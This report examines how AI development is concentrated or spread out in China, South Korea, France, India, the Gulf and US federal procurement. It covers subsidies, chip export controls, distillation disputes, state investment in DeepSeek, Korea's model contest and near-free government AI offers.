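Many AI developers in China work near the frontier, even though the central government is strong enough to put all its support behind one company. They include large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and newer ones such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Several publish their models' weights. Chinese cities compete with one another to subsidise computing for start-ups.

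### Why there are so many developers

At first the government chose favourites. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named a "national team" and gave each member a field: driverless cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. SenseTime joined the next year for computer vision, and by the end of 2019 the team had 15 members. None was assigned general-purpose language models, so no company had an official claim to lead when ChatGPT made them the centre of the industry in late 2022.

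Much of the support for newcomers came from provinces and cities. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains that local officials win promotion by showing results in industries that Beijing prioritizes. Each therefore wants its own AI companies and copies subsidies that have worked elsewhere, and a start-up that one city turns down can try another. The central government encourages this local competition by requiring provinces to add their own money to its national AI fund's investments.

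The drawback is a lot of duplication. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* says that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. It interprets this turnover as a likely sign of industrial policy at work, while others see a bubble about to burst. On either interpretation, the number of companies founded is a poor predictor of how many will last.

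Computing vouchers are the most common local subsidy. A city typically pays 30 to 60 per cent of a start-up's bill for rented computing. Vouchers are usually worth $140,000 to $200,000, though DeepSeek's home province of Zhejiang has offered up to $1.1 million, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $200,000 buys 100,000 hours, enough to run about 140 chips for a month. That can train a small specialised model but not a large general one. An analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* pointed out that vouchers also do not relieve the shortage of chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, some of the subsidy probably goes to data-centre owners, who can charge higher rents.

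Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing also restrained the companies best placed to dominate AI. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants choose between its site and its competitors', and they blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies that Tencent backed. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, and the success of ChatGPT explains that timing better than the crackdown does, because the crackdown also frightened the investors that start-ups need. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the balance between control and growth shifts with how China's leaders judge its technology and economy. Growth had again become the priority when the two start-ups were founded.

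Large platforms still invested in the new companies after the crackdown. Angela Zhang, a law professor writing in The Wire China, notes that Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and has paid for some of its stakes in cloud credits, which tie the start-ups to its data centres. Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI worked similarly. The three developers compete with one another and with Alibaba's own Qwen models, but they share an investor, so a simple count of developers overstates their independence even before considering the state's influence.

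### What the state orders and what companies choose

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan. It aims for 70 per cent integration of AI into six broad areas, including science and industry, by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Nobody can measure "integration" precisely, so local officials have plenty of freedom in how they meet the target. Because the plan mainly concerns the use of AI, some cities issue model vouchers, which help small businesses pay for access to models built by others.

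Beijing favours open models, but it does not make companies publish them.

| | What the state does | What companies decide |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | Requires a security review and registration | Whether to offer one |
| Model weights | Encourages publication, sometimes with a cash reward | Whether to publish, when and on what terms |
| Training on other models' answers | Encourages the technique | Which models to learn from |
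| Chips | Obstructs Nvidia imports and favours Chinese chips | Whether to rent Nvidia chips abroad |

Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for making a model open source, and 5 million yuan for AI products for manufacturing and heavy industry. The open-source payment is too small to explain why DeepSeek opens its models, since DeepSeek raised tens of billions of yuan in 2026. ByteDance has kept the main models for Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, closed. Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). ByteDance's choice suggests that Beijing has not ordered developers to open their models.

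Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to release open models. A developer with too few chips to serve the whole world can let users run its model on their own chips. Foreign businesses that would never send confidential data to China can use an open model while keeping that data in their own data centres. Releasing open models also makes an unfamiliar company known quickly. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Alibaba can also make money by renting out the computers that run the models it gives away.

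The disadvantage of releasing a model openly is lost revenue, because any cloud company can host the model and undercut the developer that paid to train it. In the formula for how many firms a market can support, N ≤ (p − c)Q/F, wide adoption raises sales (Q), but openness pushes the price (p) down towards the running cost (c). A developer with such thin margins depends on investors, and many of the largest investors in China are state-owned.

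Registration favours concentration more directly. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the Chinese public. To register, they must show, among other things, that they filter forbidden content. Much of that work costs a small developer as much as a large one. Model vouchers add to the effect because businesses can spend them only on registered models. Still, the regulator counted 346 registered services by the end of March 2025, so the burden has not closed the market.

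### The chip shortage and Huawei

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers got round the restrictions by buying smuggled chips and by legally renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users, and gives existing sites 90 days to get one. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reports that Moonshot had depended on foreign data centres for the vast majority of its Nvidia chips, and that it has cancelled a $150 million deal for more in Indonesia.

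The US and Chinese governments have both contributed to the shortage. China's government has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, and Nvidia announced in November that it was halting all sales to China. The city of Beijing repays 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on foreign ones.

American and Chinese policies both make Chinese developers more dependent on Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. American controls make it hard for Huawei to buy this memory abroad. Huawei has shelved overseas sales of its AI chips because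 it cannot meet demand even in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

The gap is narrower at single sites, but still large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the cooling units on the buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. From the amount of heat these units could remove, they estimated how much power the computers inside could use. They inferred the likely chips from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time. They concluded that the working buildings hold the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

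Cottier and Bye's method gives a wide 90 per cent range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. They think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the gap with Colossus 2 is too large for either point to matter much. On Epoch AI's figures, all the chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would not fill one Colossus 2.

### Learning from American models

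Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets developers save on research and computing. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI had paid to develop the ability to produce those answers, and the researchers could reuse them as often as they liked. The researchers warned that too much distillation could discourage original work.

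On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called the practice "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They described fake accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. They argued that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training a model left out the cost of data obtained this way. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker charge than saying the government ordered it.

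According to the Associated Press (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. The ministry accused the US of seeking a monopoly in AI and threatened countermeasures. Distillation is indeed common and is not in itself illegal. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, has defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation. The dispute is about scale, concealment and breaches of the developers' terms, which restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors.

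*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. The investigation found that officials encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry but do not tell companies to distil American models. An American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had all contributed.

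According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers privately estimated in October that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. An extra three to six months is a serious loss when models improve so quickly. But Chinese developers would still be less than a year behind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mostly copy. The estimate is second-hand, however, and comes from people at a company accused of distillation. It also concerns future models, whose developers can still use what they have already learned from American ones.

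Distillation reduces concentration among model developers by lowering the cost of following the leader. It may also reduce the leader's reward for going first. OpenAI and Anthropic have policed it much more aggressively since September, and their newer models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The American agencies recommended a similar approach, without telling the affected users that their answers are weaker. Honest customers wrongly suspected by a developer will also get worse answers and may never know why.

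### Do chip controls spread AI or concentrate it?

Some analysts think that export controls have unintentionally spread AI. Companies that could not buy enough chips had to get more out of each one, and the resulting methods and open models are now available to everyone. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shift in chip supply to efficient open-weight models and to the wider use of Chinese hardware. Others claim that the controls deprive smaller Chinese developers of chips and leave the market to companies that can get them some other way.

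The first claim is right that chip shortages pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives examples of how Chinese companies adapted, such as answering many users' requests in one large batch. Developers with plenty of chips also want to save money, but they have less need to. The link between chip shortages and openness is weaker. Meta published the weights of its Llama models without any shortage of chips, and ByteDance kept its models closed under the same export controls as DeepSeek.

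Adaptation also relied on chips that the controls had failed to keep out. When SemiAnalysis looked at DeepSeek, most of its models' output still came from Western hardware, and using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of the difficulty to buggy and poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for several more years when they can get them. Because developers built the efficient open models of 2025 and 2026 with restricted access to Western chips, those models are a poor guide to what the same companies could do with no access.

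Support for the second claim is growing. Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model, which is winning customers in the US, partly on the foreign data centres that now need licences. Large companies have more alternatives. Alibaba designs its own chips, and the food-delivery giant Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim. Few start-ups could assemble such a cluster. When chips are this scarce, Huawei's decisions about whom to supply also affect which developers can keep training.

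Looser export controls would give China more computing power, but not necessarily more independent developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The largest companies might buy most of these chips, but start-ups could then rent from several cloud providers with spare capacity instead of competing for a small supply from Huawei.

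This evidence suggests that the controls helped to spread efficient methods and open models across the world while concentrating the supply of chips inside China. The new licensing rule will provide a better test once the 90 days end in February 2027. If only companies with their own chips or priority access to Huawei's go on releasing strong models, the effect on supply will have outweighed the pressure to be efficient. The crackdown on distillation began only two months before the rule, so it will be hard to separate their effects.

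### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek long had no outside investors because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund that paid for it. By May 2026 it wanted money for computing and higher salaries. Quartz (2026) reported that DeepSeek was in talks with the national AI fund about a round of $3 billion to $4 billion, at a valuation of up to $50 billion. The AI fund has 60 billion yuan from the government's third semiconductor fund and is meant to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. Early reports suggested that the semiconductor fund might lead the round.

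Liang led DeepSeek's funding round himself, which kept the company under his control, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The round closed in June and raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of roughly 350 billion. A second round followed within months. DeepSeek turned away funds that pooled individuals' money and preferred government and corporate investors, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026). Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest backers, and the target valuation was about 500 billion yuan ($75 billion). The final sum was nearly $16 billion, and the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

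These figures limit how large the national fund's stake can be, though they do not give its exact size. If both valuations include the new money, the first round sold about 14 per cent of DeepSeek and the second about 21 per cent. Because the second round diluted the first, the new shares from both rounds make up about a third of the company. State investors hold only part of that third, because Liang, Tencent, CATL and others bought the rest. The state investors cannot outvote Liang unless their shares carry special rights.

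The state may have invested in DeepSeek to coordinate it with the rest of the Chinese supply chain, rather than to gain votes in the company. Zhang argues that Beijing runs its technology industry much as a company runs a digital platform, by attracting businesses with subsidies, setting rules for how they deal with one another and making it hard for them to leave. If DeepSeek designs its widely used open models to run well on Huawei's chips, developers elsewhere have a reason to buy those chips. Zhang therefore thinks it naive to see the investment simply as support for a national champion. But DeepSeek was already working with Huawei before the state invested, and the American export controls gave it enough reason to do so without state investment.

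The state also has power over developers it has no stake in. It decides which chatbots may serve the public and which chips may enter the country, and it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. Chinese developers compete hard for customers and engineers, and a business that dislikes DeepSeek's prices can switch to Moonshot, but every provider of a public chatbot in China must follow the rules on political content. Beijing has less control over Chinese open models abroad, where users can change a downloaded model's answers and no government can recall the copies.

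## South Korea's model contest and other national champions

Chinese cities can back dozens of AI developers and let most of them fail. A smaller country has fewer chips and engineers to divide, so its government faces a harder choice between favouring one national champion, a domestic company meant to compete with foreign leaders, and paying several developers to compete with one another. South Korea chose a contest in 2025. By late 2026 it was also planning a much larger project that might bring its top developers together in one company.

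Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that governments want domestic AI for national security, economic growth, better public services and models that suit local languages and values. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fear of losing access to foreign models has made South Korea's effort more urgent. A government worried about access needs one capable domestic developer, while a government that wants low prices and new ideas needs several.

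### One firm or several

The best argument for a single champion is that chips are scarce. A training run that occupies 10,000 chips for two months would take about 20 months on 1,000 of the same chips, and by then the model's design would be out of date. Ten teams with 1,000 chips each might therefore produce ten models that few people want. The teams would also each buy or collect much of the same data.

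The argument for several firms is that officials do not know in advance which one will succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a champion with all the chips has a 50 per cent chance of building a competitive model. If five teams share the chips and each has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

and the contest is the better bet. If a fifth of the chips gives each team only a 10 per cent chance, the figure falls to 41 per cent and the champion is better. So the choice depends on how steeply a team's prospects fall as it gets fewer chips. The calculation also flatters the contest, because it treats the teams' luck as independent, when one leap by foreign developers could leave all five behind.

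Another risk is that officials might keep funding a failing champion to avoid looking foolish for having picked it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state that part-owns an AI company may also become less willing to investigate it or to challenge anti-competitive conduct. A contest gives officials some evidence for their choice, but they still write the rules and could use them to favour a particular company.

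### Five teams and two cuts

South Korea tried to get the benefits of both concentration and diffusion by starting with several teams and giving more chips to fewer of them at each stage. Its science ministry launched the project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

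The ministry cut Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. Teams were supposed to build their models from scratch, and the ministry ruled that Naver Cloud's was not independent enough because it reused an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. This rule keeps teams from saving time by building on open models, as developers elsewhere do, even though Alibaba cannot take back a component that a Korean company has already downloaded. But a team that relies on other people's components may not learn to make its own, and would be stuck with the old one if the next version were closed.

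The ministry then drew criticism for changing its rules to add a place for another team. The place went to the start-up Motif Technologies in February.

In the second round Motif produced the strongest model by one common measure and still lost. Its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. That put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three. It did not publish each team's scores, but its summary figures included these:

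| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User evaluation | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. The ministry praised SK Telecom's large commercial deployments and Upstage's integration with the web portal Daum. These are reasonable criteria for a publicly funded model, but they favour companies that already have a way to reach customers, an advantage a start-up can't make up for by training a better model. Motif asked whether the people in the user tests knew whose model they were judging, since a familiar brand might have swayed them.

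*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes another complaint, about the conversion of index scores into points. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and Motif's lead of 16 over LG shrank to about four. That is what happens if the ministry awards one point for every four on the index:

(47 − 31) × 25/100 = 4

If the best model had received all 25 points and the others had been scored in proportion, LG would have trailed by 25 × (1 − 31/47), or about 8.5 points. The widest gaps in the expert and user scores add up to 7.4 points. The choice of scale may therefore have decided which teams stayed in the contest, but the ministry did not publish the remaining benchmark points by team, and those could have offset the difference.

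The ministry replied that the companies had agreed to the criteria beforehand. But the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changed every three to six months.

Motif's result is also evidence against choosing a champion early. Motif was not among the five teams selected in August 2025, so a government that had picked one of them and ended the contest would have missed the developer with the highest score a year later.

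### Ten thousand chips for a new project

In October the ministry announced a separate frontier AI project, for which it had set aside 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). The contest will continue alongside the project.

| | Model contest | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Two finalists, due in February 2027 | Open to other firms; possibly one joint company |
| Nvidia chips | About 1,000 for each finalist | 10,000 of a newer type |
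| Form of support | Grants | State shareholding, with matching private money |
| Aim | Originally 95 per cent of the leading models' performance | To come close to the best Chinese open models |

Ryu said the contestants had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooled resources (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). They are well placed to know, but they also hope to receive the funding. Ryu added that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated. A public loss, even a narrow one, may make it harder for a firm to win customers.

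The sums still look small beside American spending. The state's 4.7 trillion won equals about two days of the capital investment that the OECD expects from the five largest American technology firms in 2026. With the private money that officials hope to attract, the total might reach 16 trillion won, or about a week of that investment. In an interview with 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, Ryu said that competing with those firms on equal terms was unrealistic. Matching the best Chinese open models is a more plausible aim, because China's developers also work with few chips.

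Worry about favouritism has already changed the plan. The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026) reports that Bae told parliament in October that raising their allocation from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like a gift to particular companies. The ministry therefore chose an open call and a shareholding instead of a grant. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, objected that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could still amount to a monopoly privilege, and demanded records showing who had approved the plan. Bae replied that officials had not taken minutes at every meeting.

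An open call prevents an automatic award, but if one joint company receives all 10,000 chips, no Korean rival will be able to match it, however fairly the ministry chose its members. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the contest's models would keep many users once a frontier model existed, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Bae answers that many industries need cheap, fast, specialised models, not all of which have to be huge.

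Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It cut planned spending by a new "future response fund" from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The frontier project's money was to come through that fund. But the ministry's total for AI after the vote was 9.4 trillion won (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*), about the same as it had proposed, so the project probably survived without a large cut. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February.

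### The firms that lost

The number of finalists understates how many independent developers South Korea has, because eliminated companies, including Naver, Kakao and Motif, still develop models. Some developers are now bidding together, however. In August the government invited bids to build a cybersecurity model. Observers expected three consortia, but on the last day four developers from the model contest formed two bids. Naver Cloud joined forces with LG's companies, and SK Telecom recruited Upstage, according to 최 (2026), in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*.

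Another programme spreads the work more widely. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will launch free assistants built on Korean models on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Officials told 서 (2026), for *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, that the proposed 2027 budget of 250 billion won was enough to rent about 2,000 Nvidia chips and serve ten million people a day. That comes to 25,000 won, or about $19, a year for each daily user at full capacity. The programme gives three groups a chance to win users from ChatGPT. It may also hurt Korean start-ups outside those groups, which would have to charge for something the state gives away.

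### Champions in France, India and the Gulf

France's champion, Mistral, attracted private investors as well as the state investment bank Bpifrance. The largest was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025. In late 2023 Mistral lobbied against binding duties on foundation models in the EU's AI Act, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position. Lighter rules would have lowered costs for American developers as well as small European ones. A few months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which made a small investment and began selling Mistral's models through its cloud.

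Political support did not bring Mistral many consumers. According to Tan, Jackson and colleagues' *Airbus for AI* (2025), Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, had less than 4 per cent of the French market in July 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market. Those figures are old for this industry and leave out business customers, among whom Tan and colleagues saw Mistral having some success.

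India has concentrated support on Sarvam, one of its 12 chosen model developers. Kalash describes reports that the government could take a small stake in the company in return. The size and terms are not public, but a rough calculation can indicate what might be reasonable. Sarvam's reported six months on 4,096 H100 chips amount to about 18 million GPU-hours. At the lowest bid under India's programme, those hours would cost about $32 million, and a 40 per cent subsidy would be worth about $13 million. At a hypothetical valuation of $500 million, that subsidy would buy about 2.5 per cent of Sarvam.

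A government stake in Sarvam lets taxpayers share in a success they helped pay for, but it also gives the government a reason to favor Sarvam over the other 11 developers when it buys AI or allocates more chips. Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold such shares, without voting rights, and that public contracts stay open to competitors. These limits would help, but ministers would still know which company's success benefits the fund.

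In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the state is the developer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, one of which led Hugging Face's ranking of open models in 2023 before other developers overtook it. Abu Dhabi's oil money means it can keep funding the institute through years of losses, but also that it has less need to notice when customers prefer other models.

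The Emirati government has since tied itself more closely to American companies. According to Chatham House, it agreed to host a one-gigawatt Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI's first outside the US. The site will spread computing capacity to another region without adding another frontier developer. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain puts more emphasis on independence and Arabic models, though Huawei's cloud business is also important in the country.

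### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues think separate national efforts are too small, and propose that middle powers such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea create a shared developer. They base the proposal on Airbus, which European governments set up when no single country's aircraft industry could compete with Boeing. Each country would contribute an existing company or laboratory, such as Mistral or Japan's RIKEN institute. The shared company would pool chips and staff for pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, and sell access through one interface. Members would then adapt the models to their own languages and run them in local data centres.

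The proposal also addresses the risk of foreigners buying a national champion. The American chip designer AMD bought Silo, a Finnish developer that had used public supercomputers, so some of the benefit of Finnish and EU support went abroad. Governments that jointly owned a developer could refuse such an offer.

Airbus could give the wings to Britain and much of the fuselage to Germany. A training run is harder to divide, because the chips must exchange data constantly and work best in one place. Members would therefore argue about which country gets the main site. Slow decisions would also hurt an AI company more, because a leading model may be out of date within months, while airliners sell for decades. Tan and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest starting with four laboratories instead of twenty. They would also build demand for existing open models before spending $2 billion on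 a new one, which is close to the opposite of South Korea's plan.

If four national developers that could not reach the frontier became one that could, the world would have three fewer developers but one more serious competitor to the American and Chinese leaders. This would probably be good for customers, but less good for researchers and start-ups whose country no longer had an independent developer to work with.

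### Dependence on Nvidia and American clouds

A national champion can reduce concentration worldwide while increasing it at home, but the effect at home depends on what customers are allowed to buy. Korean businesses can still use ChatGPT or DeepSeek, so even a single Korean developer would have little power over prices. A public agency required to buy Korean AI would not have those alternatives. Companies and academics are urging the government to become an early customer for Korean AI, according to 김. If it agrees, the number of domestic developers will matter much more.

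The effect is clearer at the chip layer. About 82 per cent of the money for South Korea's frontier project, 3.85 trillion won, is for Nvidia's chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that such national projects bring Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, and that Nvidia has led or supported the building of AI data centres in 25 countries. As with public compute, much of the spending goes to the most concentrated layer of AI supply. Upstage's work with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI offers a small alternative, and the ministry counted it in Upstage's favour.

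Meinhardt and colleagues also found that most smaller companies selling "sovereign" AI build on foreign technology. American cloud companies offer local data storage and encryption keys that the customer controls. But Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, a promise they would not need to make if local storage put a service beyond the reach of American law.

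Owning chips still gives a country more security than renting a service. If Nvidia stopped selling to South Korea, the 10,000 chips already there would keep working for years, although they would gradually fall behind newer ones. If an American developer or cloud company cut off access to a model running on the company's own machines, Korean users could lose it the same day.

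## The US government as AI customer and possible shareholder

The US government buys from most of the leading American AI developers, and officials have reportedly discussed having the government own part of one. Its contracts come with security rules and other terms that few private customers could impose, and these affect which developers can compete.

### Why public contracts favour large suppliers

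A developer needs security approval before an agency can use its model for sensitive work. Vetting Anthropic to support classified projects took 18 months, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also needed separate authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services. The cost of such approvals is largely fixed, so it takes a larger share of a smaller supplier's sales. A hypothetical $5 million cost would equal 1 per cent of federal sales for a supplier selling $500 million and 50 per cent for one selling $10 million.

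The delay may matter more than the cost. A newcomer with an excellent model may not get clearance until that model is out of date, while an established supplier can use the same clearance for successive models. A newcomer can sell through a company that already has approval, as Anthropic did when the Defense Department began using its national security model, Claude Gov, on partners' platforms in March 2025. But the partner then controls the newcomer's access to the customer, and it may be a hyperscaler with its own models.

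Once an agency has built its systems around one model, changing suppliers is expensive. Staff have written instructions that suit that model, connected it to databases and tested the results. Another model may respond differently, so they must repeat much of the work. If moving costs S and the next contract lasts T years, the current supplier can charge up to

extra yearly price = S/T

more than an equally good competitor before the agency saves money by leaving. Suppose an agency has 40 internal tools and would spend $50,000 adapting each one. Moving costs $2 million, so on a four-year contract the current supplier can charge an extra $500,000 a year.

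That prospect gives suppliers a reason to sell the first year for almost nothing. The agency does not necessarily lose money, because suppliers competing for its business may offer an early discount as large as the later premium. But many small developers lack the cash to offer such a discount.

Bundling makes entry harder still. A company that supplies an agency's office software can add an AI assistant to the existing contract, but a developer that sells only an assistant has to persuade officials to make a separate purchase of something they already seem to have.

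Agencies can also use their purchases to spread supply among several developers. They can divide the work, keep their data in common formats and reserve the right to change models during a contract. If the 40 tools call their model through a standard interface, adapting each one to a new model might cost $10,000 instead of $50,000, and the most the supplier could add to its price would fall to $100,000 a year. But the agency has to test more than one model and may lose volume discounts.

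### The 2025 buying rules

The White House budget office adopted several of these ideas in its director's April 2025 memo to federal agencies, Vought (2025), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Under the memo, AI contracts must include protection against vendor lock-in, such as portable data and models, transparent prices, help with moving to a new supplier, or rights to the code and models that a supplier produces for the agency. An agency that decides not to renew a contract should also arrange access to its data straight away.

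Contracts must also bar suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. This protects confidential information and prevents the current supplier from using its government contract to gain a training advantage that competitors cannot match.

A footnote in Vought's memo also suggests that agencies should favour bidders that charge everyone the same public prices and avoid bulk discounts, minimum spending requirements and deals that tie one product to another. These criteria are optional, but the basic protection against lock-in is mandatory.

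The memo has large exemptions. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, or common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Software that people use mainly for its AI would probably still be covered. The line between these two kinds of software will be hard to draw as office programs, where bundling is easiest, gain more AI functions. The memo also tells agencies to buy American AI where the law allows, which protects domestic developers from foreign competitors.

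### Offers of a dollar or less

Four months later the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, began announcing very cheap offers from AI companies.

| Product | Price to the government | Length of offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 | One year |
| Google's Gemini for Government | 47 cents per agency | Through 2026 |
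| xAI's Grok | 42 cents per agency | 18 months |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Free with its top government office plan | Up to 12 months |

At an assumed commercial price of $20 per person a month, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $2.4 million a year for an AI assistant. A large developer can afford to give its assistant to many agencies for free, but few start-ups can. Microsoft also bundled its offer, giving Copilot free only to agencies that already had its most expensive office plan.

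The GSA announced all five offers before the budget office's rules took effect. Those rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025 and to renewals after that date. The rules' protection against lock-in therefore applies to these offers only at renewal, when agencies may already depend on the product. Agencies will learn how much that dependence costs from the price they pay to renew.

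Britain went through a similar sequence with the American data company Palantir. In March 2020 Palantir began working on the National Health Service's Covid-19 data for £1. That December it received a two-year contract worth about £23 million. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to connect data across the health service in England. The health service held a competition for the last contract, so the £1 price does not fully explain the result. But by then Palantir had more than three years' experience with the data, which no other bidder could offer.

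The American offers are less likely to give one company such a head start, because several developers made them within two months. The GSA also opened a shared site, USAi, where agencies could try models from different developers. Staff who regularly use several models are less likely to build everything around one.

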